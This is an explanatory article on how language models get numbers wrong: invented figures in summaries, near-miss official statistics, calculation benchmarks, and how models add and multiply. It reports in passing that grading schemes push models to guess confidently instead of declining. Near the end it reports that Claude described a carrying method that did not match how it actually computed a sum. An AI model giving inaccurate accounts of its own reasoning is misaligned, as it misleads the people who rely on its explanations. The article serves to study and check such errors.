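They had found the excess of 1s in Mistral-7B, the kind of model that Li and Liu fine-tuned, across seven sets of more than 1,000 problems each. The problems included sums, roots and number sequences.

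Shao and colleagues then looked for the source of the bias inside a model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the logit lens shows which token would be most likely if the model stopped at a given layer. They picked cases where 1, 3 and 6 were equally likely at a middle layer, and found that the probability of 1 grew fastest in the later layers. Much of the bias came from a small group of neurons in the late layers. Switching those off corrected some of the wrong answers, which is evidence that the bias causes some of the errors, but not all.

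Digit bias affects which digits a model writes once it has started a number, but it doesn't explain why the model writes a number at all. It also doesn't fully explain Li and Liu's amounts. Under Benford's law, 2 should be much more common than 8, yet the eight amounts contain three 8s and no 2s. The fine-tuning examples probably contributed too.

### Why a model guesses instead of declining

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give two reasons why models answer when they don't know. One concerns the initial training on large amounts of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one from the others. Kalai and colleagues show that a model can be turned into a judge of whether a statement is valid, by accepting only statements to which it gives a high enough probability. They then prove that, under certain conditions,

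rate of wrong statements ≳ 2 × rate of wrong judgements.

A model that can't tell someone's real birthday from the 364 wrong dates will also produce wrong dates. For facts like this, the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A small company's quarterly revenue may be a similar case. The result applies to models before they are trained to be chatbots, and a finished model can still decline to answer.

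Their other reason is the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right then expects 0.2 points from guessing and none from declining, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer costs L points and the chance of being right is p, a guess is worth

p − L(1 − p),

which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of one point, guessing pays above 50% confidence. With a penalty of three points it pays above 75%, and with nine points above 90%. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

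OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on a set of factual questions called SimpleQA. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions, while the older o4-mini declined only 1%. o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy, but it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong.

In a later experiment, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, put 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models of late 2025. As a simple precaution, they then had the model answer twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its scores with a one-point penalty for wrong answers imply that those fell much further, from 44% to 14%. Judged by accuracy alone, GPT-5 would still look worse with the precaution. Telling the models about the penalty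 made them decline more often, but with penalties of three or nine points, all four still scored below zero without the precaution, so they would have done better by never answering.

Grading can't explain the change Li and Liu observed, because their fine-tuning gave the model examples to imitate and did not score its answers. The incentive from grading more plausibly explains the behavior of general-purpose chatbots, whose developers compare successive versions on such tests.

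### How often leading models guess in 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) also names accuracy-based testing as a likely cause of unreliable answers. Its benchmark, which the testing company Artificial Analysis runs, subtracts a point for a wrong answer and nothing for declining. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of all those it answered wrongly, answered only partly or declined.

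In the first results, published in November 2025, the lowest rate was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high. A year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. Between the two releases, the company removed questions that had become too easy, so the results are not strictly comparable, but the best models have clearly become much more willing to decline.

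The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, still guesses often. It answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly, roughly two thirds of the questions it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Gemini would be safer for someone who can't check every figure, though someone who can might prefer Claude's extra correct answers. The questions cover many kinds of facts, so the rates for figures alone could differ.

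### Matching every number to the source text

The most direct way to check a summary is to look for each of its numbers in the source. The checker lists the numbers with their units, converts them to a common scale and applies the rounding test. Suppose a report gives revenue of $2,847 million. A summary with "USD 2.8 billion" passes because it differs by 0.047 billion, which is within the limit of 0.05, while "USD 2.9 billion" fails because it differs by 0.053 billion. Tables in company accounts often state amounts in thousands and show losses in brackets, so the conversion needs care. In six of the seven false alarms about overt amounts in Li and Liu's sample, the original model had copied a figure correctly.

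Some numbers in a summary don't appear in the source but can be calculated from it. If revenue rose from $200 million to $230 million, the summary can give growth of 15%, and recalculating will confirm it. But a checking program should not try every possible calculation, because an invented percentage would often match one by chance. Thirty numbers form 870 ordered pairs, each of which gives a percentage change.

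Invented figures can match the source by chance even without calculation. If a long report contains 20 of the whole percentages from 1% to 50%, an invented whole percentage picked at random from that range has a 40% chance of matching one. This is another reason for the checker to compare what the numbers describe as well as their values. Matching numbers also misses claims without numbers, such as "stable debt levels", and figures that the summary wrongly left out. A match doesn't prove that the source is right either, because a web page used as a source may itself contain invented figures.

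This check can also flag a real figure. A model might take a company's revenue from its training data and add it to a summary of a text that doesn't mention it. Checking the company's accounts shows whether the figure is real.

### Looking for amounts that recur

Template injection is much easier to detect in a hundred summaries than in one. A checker can collect summaries of unrelated companies, remove the amounts that match their own sources, and count how often each remaining amount appears. Li and Liu suggest treating any figure that appears in more than 10% of outputs, regardless of the input, as a sign of template injection. Repetition may not show up in a small sample. If an amount appears in 10% of summaries, the chance of seeing it at least twice is 61% in a sample of 20 and 97% in a sample of 50.

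The test misses amounts that the model makes up anew each time. Of the 33 summaries by the calculation-trained version that contained none of the known templates, 16 still had an overt invented amount. A fixed list of suspicious amounts also goes out of date when the model changes. "USD 3.3 billion" fell from 37% of summaries to 2% with the fuller training, while "USD 1011 million" rose from 0% to 50%. Asking the same question repeatedly can't replace the list, because a memorised amount can come back every time.

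### Leaving the figure out of the input

A developer can also test a model before anyone uses it, by having it summarize texts that contain no amounts and counting how many summaries include one. Li and Liu used 120 such texts, and amounts appeared in 0.8% of the original model's summaries, compared with 90.0% and 96.7% for the fine-tuned models. No other comparison in the study separated the original model from the fine-tuned ones as clearly. The test takes little work because the checker only has to notice whether a summary contains an amount.

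Li and Liu propose that a model is unsuitable for texts without amounts if it invents figures in more than 20% of these cases. That limit is lenient, since a model could pass while inventing revenue for one company in five. A test also needs enough texts to show that the rate is low. If none of 30 summaries contains an invented amount, the true rate could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level. If none of 120 does, the upper limit is about 2.5%.

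The test measures a model's tendency to invent figures, so it can't show whether a particular summary is right. It also misses errors that occur only when the source contains figures, such as copying the wrong line of a table or adding an invented cash flow beside a correct revenue figure. To find those, a developer has to test with texts that contain figures and check each number in the summary against the source.

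## The IMF's table of G7 growth rates: close but wrong

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes growth figures and forecasts twice a year in its *World Economic Outlook*. *StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could reproduce those figures. The prompt asked for a table of "economic growth rates" for the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest issue. The G7 are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, so a complete table has 7 × 8 = 56 figures.

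They entered the prompt 25 times under three conditions. The economics blog Conversable Economist gives the results for ChatGPT:

| How they entered the prompt | Times | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| In a new conversation each time | 10 | 17% |
| Repeatedly in one conversation, with the latest *Outlook* loaded | 5 | 14% |

These may be percentages of individual figures or of countries, but not of whole tables, because ten tables marked right or wrong could only give multiples of 10%, and five could only give multiples of 20%. A count of countries would fit if 24 of 70 rows were correct, then 12 of 70, then 5 of 35. If one wrong figure in eight made a whole row count as wrong, ChatGPT may have got many more of the individual figures right.

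The three conditions are also hard to compare because a model can repeat its own answers within a conversation. Ten tables from one conversation may amount to little more than one attempt, and a lucky first table could raise the score for all ten. The same applies to the five tables made with the *Outlook* loaded. The results therefore show that loading the publication didn't solve the problem, but not that it made ChatGPT worse. The 17% comes from ten new conversations, which is closer to what ordinary users do.

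*Instilling Trust through Statistics*, by the IMF's chief statistician, Bert Kroese (2025), reports that leading models consistently failed at the same task, even when given the source, and that most of their numbers were close but incorrect. The article appeared in December 2025, so the models are probably at least a year old, and the percentages shouldn't be read as the error rate of current ones.

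A model can score as low as 17% even if all its figures are close to the official ones. Suppose it knows each growth rate to within 0.3 percentage points and picks one of the possible values at random. With one decimal place, it has seven values to choose from, from 0.3 below the official figure to 0.3 above, so it would be exactly right one time in seven, or 14%. If the IMF's percentages are shares of individual figures, ChatGPT did about that well in new conversations.

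### Why loading the publication may not have helped

A loaded document helps only if the model finds the right table and copies the right cell. Data Stewards' *Research Radar StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data*, a commentary on the IMF paper, points out that spreadsheets and static tables suit human readers but make it harder for AI systems to retrieve exact values. For example, when software turns a printed table into plain text, a figure can get separated from the year at the top of its column. The model may also have answered from its training data instead of the document.

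The wrong figures could help to separate these explanations. If Italy's figure for 2022 appears under 2021, the model probably misread the table. If a figure matches last year's *Outlook*, the model more likely recalled it or found an old copy. If it matches no published figure, the model more likely misremembered or invented it.

The prompt left some room for error too. "Economic growth" usually means growth in real GDP, which excludes inflation, but the prompt didn't specify this. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025), a set of slides, lists 20 possible sources for growth and inflation in the G7 and 11 possible indicators, including six different price indexes or deflators. A model working from memory may also misidentify "the latest issue", since the latest one in its training text may be a year or more old. In an *Outlook* from 2025, the growth rate for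 2025 is a forecast, and the next issue may change it.

For users who have only a general chatbot, Tebrake and colleagues recommend a series of prompts that starts broadly, then narrows to one dataset and finally to particular figures. For the G7 table, a user might first ask which official datasets cover economic growth, then choose the *Outlook* and name the month of the edition, and only then request the annual change in real GDP for the seven countries. This way the user can correct a wrong choice of dataset before any numbers appear. The chatbot can still copy figures incorrectly, and the IMF's longer-term solution to that is its database query tool, StatGPT.

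### A debt ratio of 117.1

Tebrake's slides also include one answer that was close but wrong. The request was for the ratio of government debt to GDP, and the answer was 117.1 percent. The October 2024 *Outlook* listed 123.256 percent for gross debt, which is everything a government owes, and 97.594 percent for net debt, which subtracts the financial assets it holds.

The answer is 6.2 percentage points below the figure for gross debt, a relative error of 5%, and 19.5 points above the figure for net debt, a relative error of 20%. It fails the rounding test against both. It would have passed as a figure for gross debt under Hung's 10% tolerance, and a user unaware of the two definitions would have had no reason to doubt it.

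The model's figure of 117.1 lies between the two official figures, 97.6 and 123.3, but this is very little evidence that the model mixed them, since any number in that range is some mixture of the two. The figure could also come from another edition of the *Outlook* or another year. If a checker found it there, it would be a wrong-series error. Otherwise, "low-precision value" is a reasonable label if the user wanted gross debt.

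The gross and net debt ratios differ by 25.7 points, about four times the gap between the model's figure and the gross ratio. Anyone checking a debt ratio should therefore establish which definition it uses before checking its precision.

### Why recalled figures blur

Crane and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how a model's memory of economic data goes wrong. They asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 for each quarter's figure ten times, averaged the answers and compared the average with the official data. Their main measure was the root mean squared error: square each error, average the squares and take the square root, so that large errors count for more. These are the results for four of the decades, in percentage points:

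| Decade | Unemployment | Inflation | GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 0.67 | 1.41 | 4.37 | 14.66 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

The two growth columns use annualised rates, which show how much output would grow in a year if it kept up the quarter's pace. An error of 1.07 points in the annualised rate is about 0.27 points in the quarter itself, which is still almost four times the error for unemployment. Unemployment changes slowly, so a model that gives the figure for a neighbouring quarter is usually almost right, while growth can change sharply from one quarter to the next.

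The older figures were less accurate, perhaps because the training text has less about them. Crane and colleagues warn against relying on that explanation alone, because the economy was also more volatile then. A model that gave a smoothed average of nearby quarters would make larger errors in volatile decades, however much training text covered them.

One source of blur is revision. Crane and colleagues looked for the weighted average of first estimates and revised figures that best matched the model's GDP answers for 1980 to 2019. When they asked for revised growth, the best fit was

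model's answer ≈ 0.59 × revised figure + 0.41 × first estimate.

For questions about the first estimate, the weights were 0.66 on the first estimate and 0.34 on the revised figure. If statisticians first put growth at 2% and later raised it to 3%, the model would on average answer about 2.6% when asked for the revised figure and 2.3% when asked for the first estimate, both close to the published numbers but matching neither.

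The blend may appear only because the researchers averaged ten answers. A model that gave the exact revised figure six times and the exact first estimate four times would produce almost the same weights. A checker should therefore compare a single answer with each edition before deciding that it matches none.

Growth in neighbouring quarters can also make the model's estimates imprecise. Crane and colleagues compared the model's errors with surprises in the next quarter's growth, measured as actual growth minus what professional forecasters had expected. In data since 1990, excluding 2020, the model's estimate for the current quarter was about 0.16 points higher for each point of surprise, even though the prompt told it not to use later information. The effect appeared only when the analysis controlled for current and past growth and the forecast itself, and Crane and colleagues call the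 evidence preliminary.

For most of the series, errors also roughly doubled over the year before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date of its last training text. News articles report a statistic at once, but books and academic papers take months or years to repeat it, so the newest figures appear less often in the training text. The model still gave numbers for quarters after its cutoff, and these followed a smooth trend. Someone who asks for growth from 2018 to 2025 may get accurate figures, less accurate ones and the model's own forecasts in the same row, all given to one decimal place.

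The experiment's design hid some of the model's uncertainty. In early trials, the model often gave a range or no answer, so the researchers told it always to give a single number. Asking for a table tends to have a similar effect, since a table has no obvious place for "between 1 and 2%". Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation either. The standard deviation of the ten answers for each quarter's GDP growth averaged 0.76 points at temperature zero and 0.79 at the default setting of one.

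*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found that models could recall exact economic and financial values from before their cutoff. Crane and colleagues, who found less accurate recall, suggested that the difference came from the particular models or prompts. The two findings are compatible, because a model can recall one series exactly and another only roughly, as Claude did with unemployment and industrial production. But neither finding gives users a way to tell whether a particular figure is exact.

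A model may also contain more accurate information than its answers show. As it processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, and uses them to predict the next token. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) trained a simple linear model, which takes a weighted sum of these numbers, to estimate statistics such as a US county's unemployment rate or a company's total assets. Its estimates were more accurate than the open-source language models' written answers, and it needed only a few dozen examples with known answers.

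Those examples could account for part of the improvement, because the linear model can learn typical values from them. But Buckmann and colleagues also improved accuracy with a method that needed no known answers for the statistic being estimated. So some of the imprecision probably arises between the hidden states and the written number. This is of little use to someone with an ordinary chatbot, who can't see the hidden states. The linear model's results are also still estimates, not published figures.

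### Are near misses more dangerous?

Kroese says that close but incorrect numbers are arguably more dangerous than wildly wrong ones, because people are less likely to notice them. Tebrake's "biggest fear" is that chatbots are so easy to use, and their results so plausible, that people will ignore the warnings that come with them.

The expected harm from an error depends on how likely people are to overlook it and how much damage it does if they do. Near misses are hard to notice, but many of them do no damage. One of Tebrake's slides lists these growth rates for 2024: 2.8% for the United States, 1.3% for Canada, 1.1% for France and the United Kingdom, 0.7% for Italy, 0.3% for Japan and 0.0% for Germany. An error of 0.3 points in any one of them would leave the United States well ahead, so it wouldn't matter to someone who only wants to know which economy grew fastest, or roughly how fast.

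The same error could move France ahead of Canada, or turn Germany's standstill into a contraction. Small errors matter when the true value is close to zero, to a legal limit or to the figure it is compared with. They also matter when money depends on the exact number. If a pension fund pays out £500 million a year and raises pensions in line with inflation, using 2.6% instead of 2.4% costs it an extra £1 million a year. A researcher who attributes a wrong figure to the IMF has misquoted it, however small the error.

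An error of a tenth or two of a percentage point may be no larger than the uncertainty in the official estimate, and official figures can be off by much more. Kroese mentions that when Nigeria's statisticians updated their methods after 20 years, the economy turned out to be almost 60% bigger than previously estimated. A model's small errors therefore matter less to someone judging the economy itself, but they can still mislead someone comparing the figure with others from the same official table.

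Readers don't know the true value, so they judge a number by what they expect. Kroese's argument also overlooks that a plausible number can therefore be far from the true one. In the 1973 trial, Perplexity's figure of 1.7% for first-quarter growth looked normal, while the official 4.9% looked odd. Kroese is right that plausible errors are dangerous, but a large one like this is as hard to notice as a small one and does far more damage.

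### How small errors grow

Even a harmless error can become a serious one when someone calculates with the figure. Suppose a country's output rises from 2.44 to 2.46 trillion dollars:

| | First year | Second year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published levels | 2.44 | 2.46 | 0.8% |
| Rounded levels | 2.4 | 2.5 | 4.2% |

Both levels pass the rounding test and the division is correct, but the growth rate is five times too high. Output rose by only 0.02 trillion, and rounding to one decimal place can change each level by up to 0.05 trillion. Levels of 2.4 and 2.5 could therefore come from any growth rate from 0% to 8.5%.

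The absolute error in a difference, a − b, is at most the absolute error in a plus the absolute error in b. If two growth rates are listed as 1.3% and 1.1%, and each could be wrong by 0.1 points, the calculated gap is 0.2 points but the true gap could be anything from 0 to 0.4.

For a ratio, the relative errors matter. If a is too high by a small fraction e, and b by a small fraction f, then

relative error of a/b ≈ e − f,

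so the largest possible relative error is about the sum of the two, ignoring their signs. In the births example, rounding made the births 2.5% too high and the population 1.3% too low, so the birth rate was about 3.8% too high. In the output example, the second year is 1.6% too high and the first 1.6% too low, which makes the ratio about 3.3% too high. Growth is that ratio minus one. The subtraction takes away nearly all of the ratio but none of the error, and leaves an error of 3.3 percentage points on a growth rate of 0.8%.

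Errors in the same direction partly cancel when two figures are compared. If a model overstated output by 2% in both years, the growth rate would still be right. Crane and colleagues found that Claude's GDP growth figures had been about 0.3 points too high on average since the 1980s. A constant error of that kind would disappear from a comparison between two quarters, but errors that vary from quarter to quarter would remain.

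The formula also shows how much precision a calculation needs. With output of about 2.4 trillion dollars, rounding levels to the nearest billion changes each by at most 0.02%. This keeps the error in the growth rate to about 0.04 points, which is good enough for one decimal place. Levels given in trillions with one decimal are too coarse to calculate the growth rate, so it is better to look up the published rate.

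Errors can also build up over time. If a country's eight growth rates in a G7 table were each 0.2 points too high, none would look strange, but compounding them would overstate the final size of its economy by about 1.6%.

### Checking a figure that looks right

A slightly wrong growth rate looks as plausible as the right one, so the checker has to open the official table. Before comparing the figures, the checker needs the exact series, year and edition, which the chatbot may have left out. The OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) warns that figures in AI-generated summaries can lose their reference period, method, caveats and footnotes about revisions. For the *Outlook*, the checker should also note whether the figure is an estimate or a forecast.

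The rounding test then shows whether the stated figure is a fair version of the official one. If it fails, the checker can try other editions. A single match is weak evidence that the model used that edition. If a near miss is equally likely to be any of the six wrong values within 0.3 points of the official figure, it has a one in six chance of matching an older edition that has one of those values. With four such editions, all different, the chance of matching one of them is two in three. Three wrong figures that all match the same edition are much better evidence, since the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 216. It is therefore better to compare a country's whole row than a single cell. Years in which the editions agree don't help identify which one the model used.

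If the row matches an older edition, the user can replace its figures with the current ones or keep them and name the edition. If it matches no edition or related series, none of its figures are safe to use, even those that happen to be right, because the next answer may get different ones right.

Decimal places in an answer should be doubted until they match a source. An answer of 117.1 implies an error of at most 0.05, but the gross debt figure was 123.256, so the actual error was more than a hundred times larger. "About 120", which is the correct figure rounded to the nearest ten, would have been more accurate. Extra decimals aren't always false, though. The *Outlook* figures on Tebrake's slide have three, and an answer of 123.256 would almost certainly have come from the IMF's own data. A growth rate of 1.14% may also be correct when the printed figure is 1.1%, but checking it requires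 the unrounded series.

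## The ORCA calculation test: right method, wrong result

ChatGPT had to find or remember every growth rate in the G7 table, but users often already have the numbers and only want a calculation, such as what a deposit will be worth in 18 months. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, October 2025) put 500 everyday questions of this kind to five chatbots. Each question matches a calculator on the Omni Calculator website, and that calculator's result served as the correct answer.

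| Chatbot | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.0% |
| Grok 4 | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.0% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 49.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2% |

Newer models have replaced all five. Most of the researchers work for Omni Calculator, which has an interest in showing that chatbots can't replace calculators. They also wrote the questions and left out the most trivial ones, so the scores don't show how often ordinary users get a wrong result.

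An answer counted as correct only if it matched every digit on the calculator's display. A chatbot that gave too few decimals was asked once for more. For a woman who is 5 feet 3 inches tall and weighs 180 pounds, the calculator gives a body mass index of 31.9. Gemini answered 31.8, which was marked wrong even though the difference has no medical importance.

Herambourg and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by cause:

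| Cause | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Rounding or precision | 34.7% |
| Calculation | 33.4% |
| Wrong method or formula | 13.4% |
| Wrong assumption | 11.8% |
| Wrong parameters, such as a misread input | 4.7% |
| Incomplete answer | 1.3% |
| Refusal | 0.6% |
| Hallucination | 0.1% |

The five scores imply 1,138 wrong answers out of 2,500, so the 0.1% attributed to invented data is a single answer. Invented data was rare because the questions supplied the inputs, such as the deposit, the interest rate and the term. The result doesn't show how often the same chatbots make up figures when the question doesn't supply them.

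"Rounding" errors here include more than a badly rounded final digit. One example is a force of 0.003839 newtons instead of 0.003827, which is 0.3% too high. A model can make an error of that size by rounding a number partway through a calculation. If all the rounding errors had counted as correct, the average score would have been 70% instead of 54%.

By these labels, about 68% of the wrong answers were arithmetic errors. But some of the published examples don't support their labels.

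### A balance above the maximum

One question was about a deposit of $50,000 at 5% a year, compounded weekly for 18 months. Each week the bank adds 1/52 of 5%, and 18 months is 78 weeks, so the balance is

50,000 × (1 + 0.05/52)⁷⁸ = $53,892.27.

Gemini and Grok gave this answer. ChatGPT gave $53,908.65, Claude $53,906.50 and DeepSeek $53,890.45. All three are within about 0.03% of the right balance, so none of them looks wrong.

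Two of them are impossible, though. Compounding more often raises the balance, but only up to a limit. Because 1 + x is never greater than eˣ,

(1 + r/n)ⁿᵗ ≤ eʳᵗ,

where r is the annual rate, n the number of times a year the bank adds interest, and t the number of years. The limit here is 50,000 × e^0.075, or $53,894.21. ChatGPT's balance is $14.44 above it and Claude's is $12.29 above it. No compounding period could produce either figure at this rate over this term.

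DeepSeek's balance is between the $53,885.81 that monthly compounding would give and the limit, as it should be, so only recomputation shows that it is $1.82 too low. Herambourg and colleagues call this a rounding issue, which is plausible because shortening the weekly rate from 0.0961538% to 0.0961% would cause an error of about the same size, giving $53,890.00.

### Retirement savings with earlier deposits

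Another question came from a 35-year-old with $40,000 in savings who plans to retire at 67, saves $500 a month and expects a return of 7%, compounded annually. The calculator gives $1,009,919.76, but Grok gave $1,056,211.38. Herambourg and colleagues attribute the error to one step, where Grok calculated that the original $40,000 would grow to $348,659 instead of $348,610.83. That mistake explains only $48 of the $46,292 difference.

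The calculator treats each year's savings as one deposit of $6,000 at the end of the year:

40,000 × 1.07³² + 6,000 × (1.07³² − 1)/0.07 = 348,610.83 + 661,308.93 = $1,009,919.76.

If the saver pays in the $6,000 at the start of each year, every deposit earns interest for one more year. The second part is then 1.07 times as large:

348,610.83 + 707,600.55 = $1,056,211.38.

This matches Grok's answer to the cent. The slip can't have affected Grok's answer, because it would have made the total $48 higher. A nine-digit match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so Grok's answer is based on a different assumption and contains no arithmetic error.

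Neither assumption really fits someone who saves every month. If each $500 earns interest from the end of the month it is deposited, the total is about $1,031,000. The calculator's figure and Grok's are the extremes, with all of a year's savings arriving as late or as early as possible. A good answer would state which timing it used.

### Lottery odds that don't follow from the mistake

A lottery draws 6 balls from 76, and the question was how likely a ticket is to match five of them. The number of possible draws is

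(76 × 75 × 74 × 73 × 72 × 71)/720 = 218,618,940.

A ticket matches exactly five balls in 420 of those draws, because any one of its six numbers can be missing and any of the 70 other balls can take its place. The odds are therefore 1 in 520,521, but ChatGPT gave 1 in 401,397. According to Herambourg and colleagues, it had calculated that there were 2,265,690,666 draws.

Dividing that number by 420 gives odds of 1 in 5,394,502. To get 1 in 401,397, ChatGPT would have needed about 168.6 million draws. The explanation therefore doesn't account for the answer, and ChatGPT must have made some other mistake, either instead of this one or after it. "Calculation error" may still be the right label.

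A rough bound shows that ChatGPT's odds are wrong. Each of the six numbers multiplied together is between 71 and 76, so the number of draws must be between 71⁶/720, about 178 million, and 76⁶/720, about 268 million. The odds must then be between 1 in 423,612 and 1 in 637,235.

### What the labels can support

The paper's appendix has only seven examples, too few to show how many of the 1,138 labels are wrong. In two of the seven, the explanation doesn't produce the answer. A third question is ambiguous. It describes seven LEDs connected in parallel with a resistor, at 12 volts and "a current of 5 mA". The expected power loss in the resistor, 42 milliwatts, is right if 5 milliamperes is the total current. Claude's answer, 294 milliwatts, is right if 5 milliamperes flows through each LED.

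The error shares are therefore rough. The distinction matters to anyone correcting an answer, because fixing Grok's multiplication would have left its total unchanged. The user needed to settle the timing of the deposits instead.

Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025) separate the causes more dependably in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*. They had a language model rewrite each wrong solution with letters in place of numbers, then used a program to compare the resulting formula with the correct one. If the formulas match, the mistake is in the arithmetic. This method would reveal an extra factor of 1.07 in Grok's retirement answer. The rewriting worked about 90% of the time, so this method also mislabels some answers.

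Yang and colleagues used it on 250 school word problems, varying the numbers. For six models that are now old, arithmetic mistakes caused 25% of the wrong answers to the original problems and 72% when the numbers went up to 9,999. ORCA's shares would probably have changed too if its questions had used larger or smaller numbers.

A final answer can also be marked correct despite faulty working. Wang, Xia and colleagues (*From Scores to Steps*, 2025) graded medical calculations step by step, checking the formula, the patient's values and the arithmetic separately. GPT-4o's score fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. Some of that fall may come from a stricter tolerance, since the original marking accepted any result within 5%.

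### How a model adds

People add from right to left, so they know each carry before they need it. A language model writes the leftmost digit first, so without written working it has to predict the carries.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated the sum while another computed the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. A model's explanation of its method can therefore be wrong even when its answer is right.

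In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose, based on three small models, that a model choosing a digit looks only one column to the right to predict the carry. In 147 + 293 = 440, the middle digits add up to 13, so there is a carry and the answer begins with 4. In 147 + 255 = 402, the middle digits add up to 9, so whether they produce a carry depends on the last digits. The model doesn't use the last digits when it chooses the first digit of the answer, so it has to guess between 3 and 4.

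As the rule predicts, Mistral and Gemma had trouble when the middle digits added up to 9 and coped well with other carries. With two numbers, a column can have 19 different sums, from 0 to 18, and only 9 forces a guess. Baeumel and colleagues therefore predict that the first digit will be right

(18 + ½)/19 = 97.4%

of the time. With four numbers, 9 of the 37 possible sums force a guess, and the prediction is 88%. But these calculations treat every sum as equally likely. With random digits, a sum of 9 occurs 10% of the time, so the rule should give 95% for two numbers, and by the same reasoning 85% for four. Mistral and Gemma got between 94.6% and 98.0% of the first digits right with two numbers, mostly a little better than pure guessing would allow.

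Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer a less abrupt version of the idea. They studied 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers in Qwen3-4B, another small model, and found that it keeps a running estimate of the carry,

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

where r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down to a whole number. The model's estimate is slightly noisy, so it makes most of its mistakes when Φ is close to a whole number.

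For the first digit of 147 + 255, Φ is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02. Wen and colleagues estimated that the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so it would push the estimate below 1 and lose the carry about 34% of the time. For 147 + 293, Φ is 1.40, so the noise is very unlikely to lose the carry. The two theories disagree about sums such as 150 + 240, where Φ is 0.90. The lookahead rule predicts a 50% chance of error, while the noise would cause an error only about 2% of the time. The theories come from studies of different models, so both could be right.

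Larger models also make carrying mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2025 to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 made errors, they mostly either got a borderline carry wrong or added the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways by a few places. These two faults explained 92% of Gemini's errors, 88% of Claude's and 63% of GPT-5's. GPT-5, which reads digits in groups of three, did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

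If a model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability p, its chance of correctly adding a sum with n borderline carries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Bie and colleagues found that this formula often fitted the errors well. Short sums have few borderline carries, so plain addition is unlikely to explain many of the wrong answers on ORCA. Compound interest and lottery odds depend more on multiplication.

### Why multiplication is harder

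When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the fourth digit from the right of the product depends on ten single-digit multiplications and their carries. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a very small model to multiply four-digit numbers. With ordinary training, it learned the digits at both ends of the product but not those in the middle, and got fewer than 1% of the products right. A model of the same size got all of them right when the researchers included the intermediate steps in its training examples at first, then gradually removed them. A model of this size can therefore do the calculation, but ordinary training didn't teach it the method.

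*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most larger models solved over 90% of three-digit multiplications without written working, but that five-digit ones were too hard even for leading models. Writing out the steps divides the problem into easier pieces, but it also gives the model more chances to shorten a number. For example, squaring 1.07 five times gives 1.07³². If a model rounds the fourth result from 2.95216 to 2.952, the $40,000 in the retirement question grows to $39 less than it should, an error similar in size to Grok's $48.

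Wrong answers to multiplication problems tend to be close to the right ones. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplications. Qwen3.5-2B got 56% right, and its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit still matched the correct one in being even or odd 93% of the time, compared with 44% by chance. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks whether a digit is even or odd more reliably than the digit itself. Models from other companies didn't show this pattern.

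### When the model runs code

A chatbot that can run code can do the arithmetic with a line of code such as `50000*(1+0.05/52)**78`. In Bie and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more accurate with code than without. The remaining errors occurred when it didn't run any code or copied the result incorrectly.

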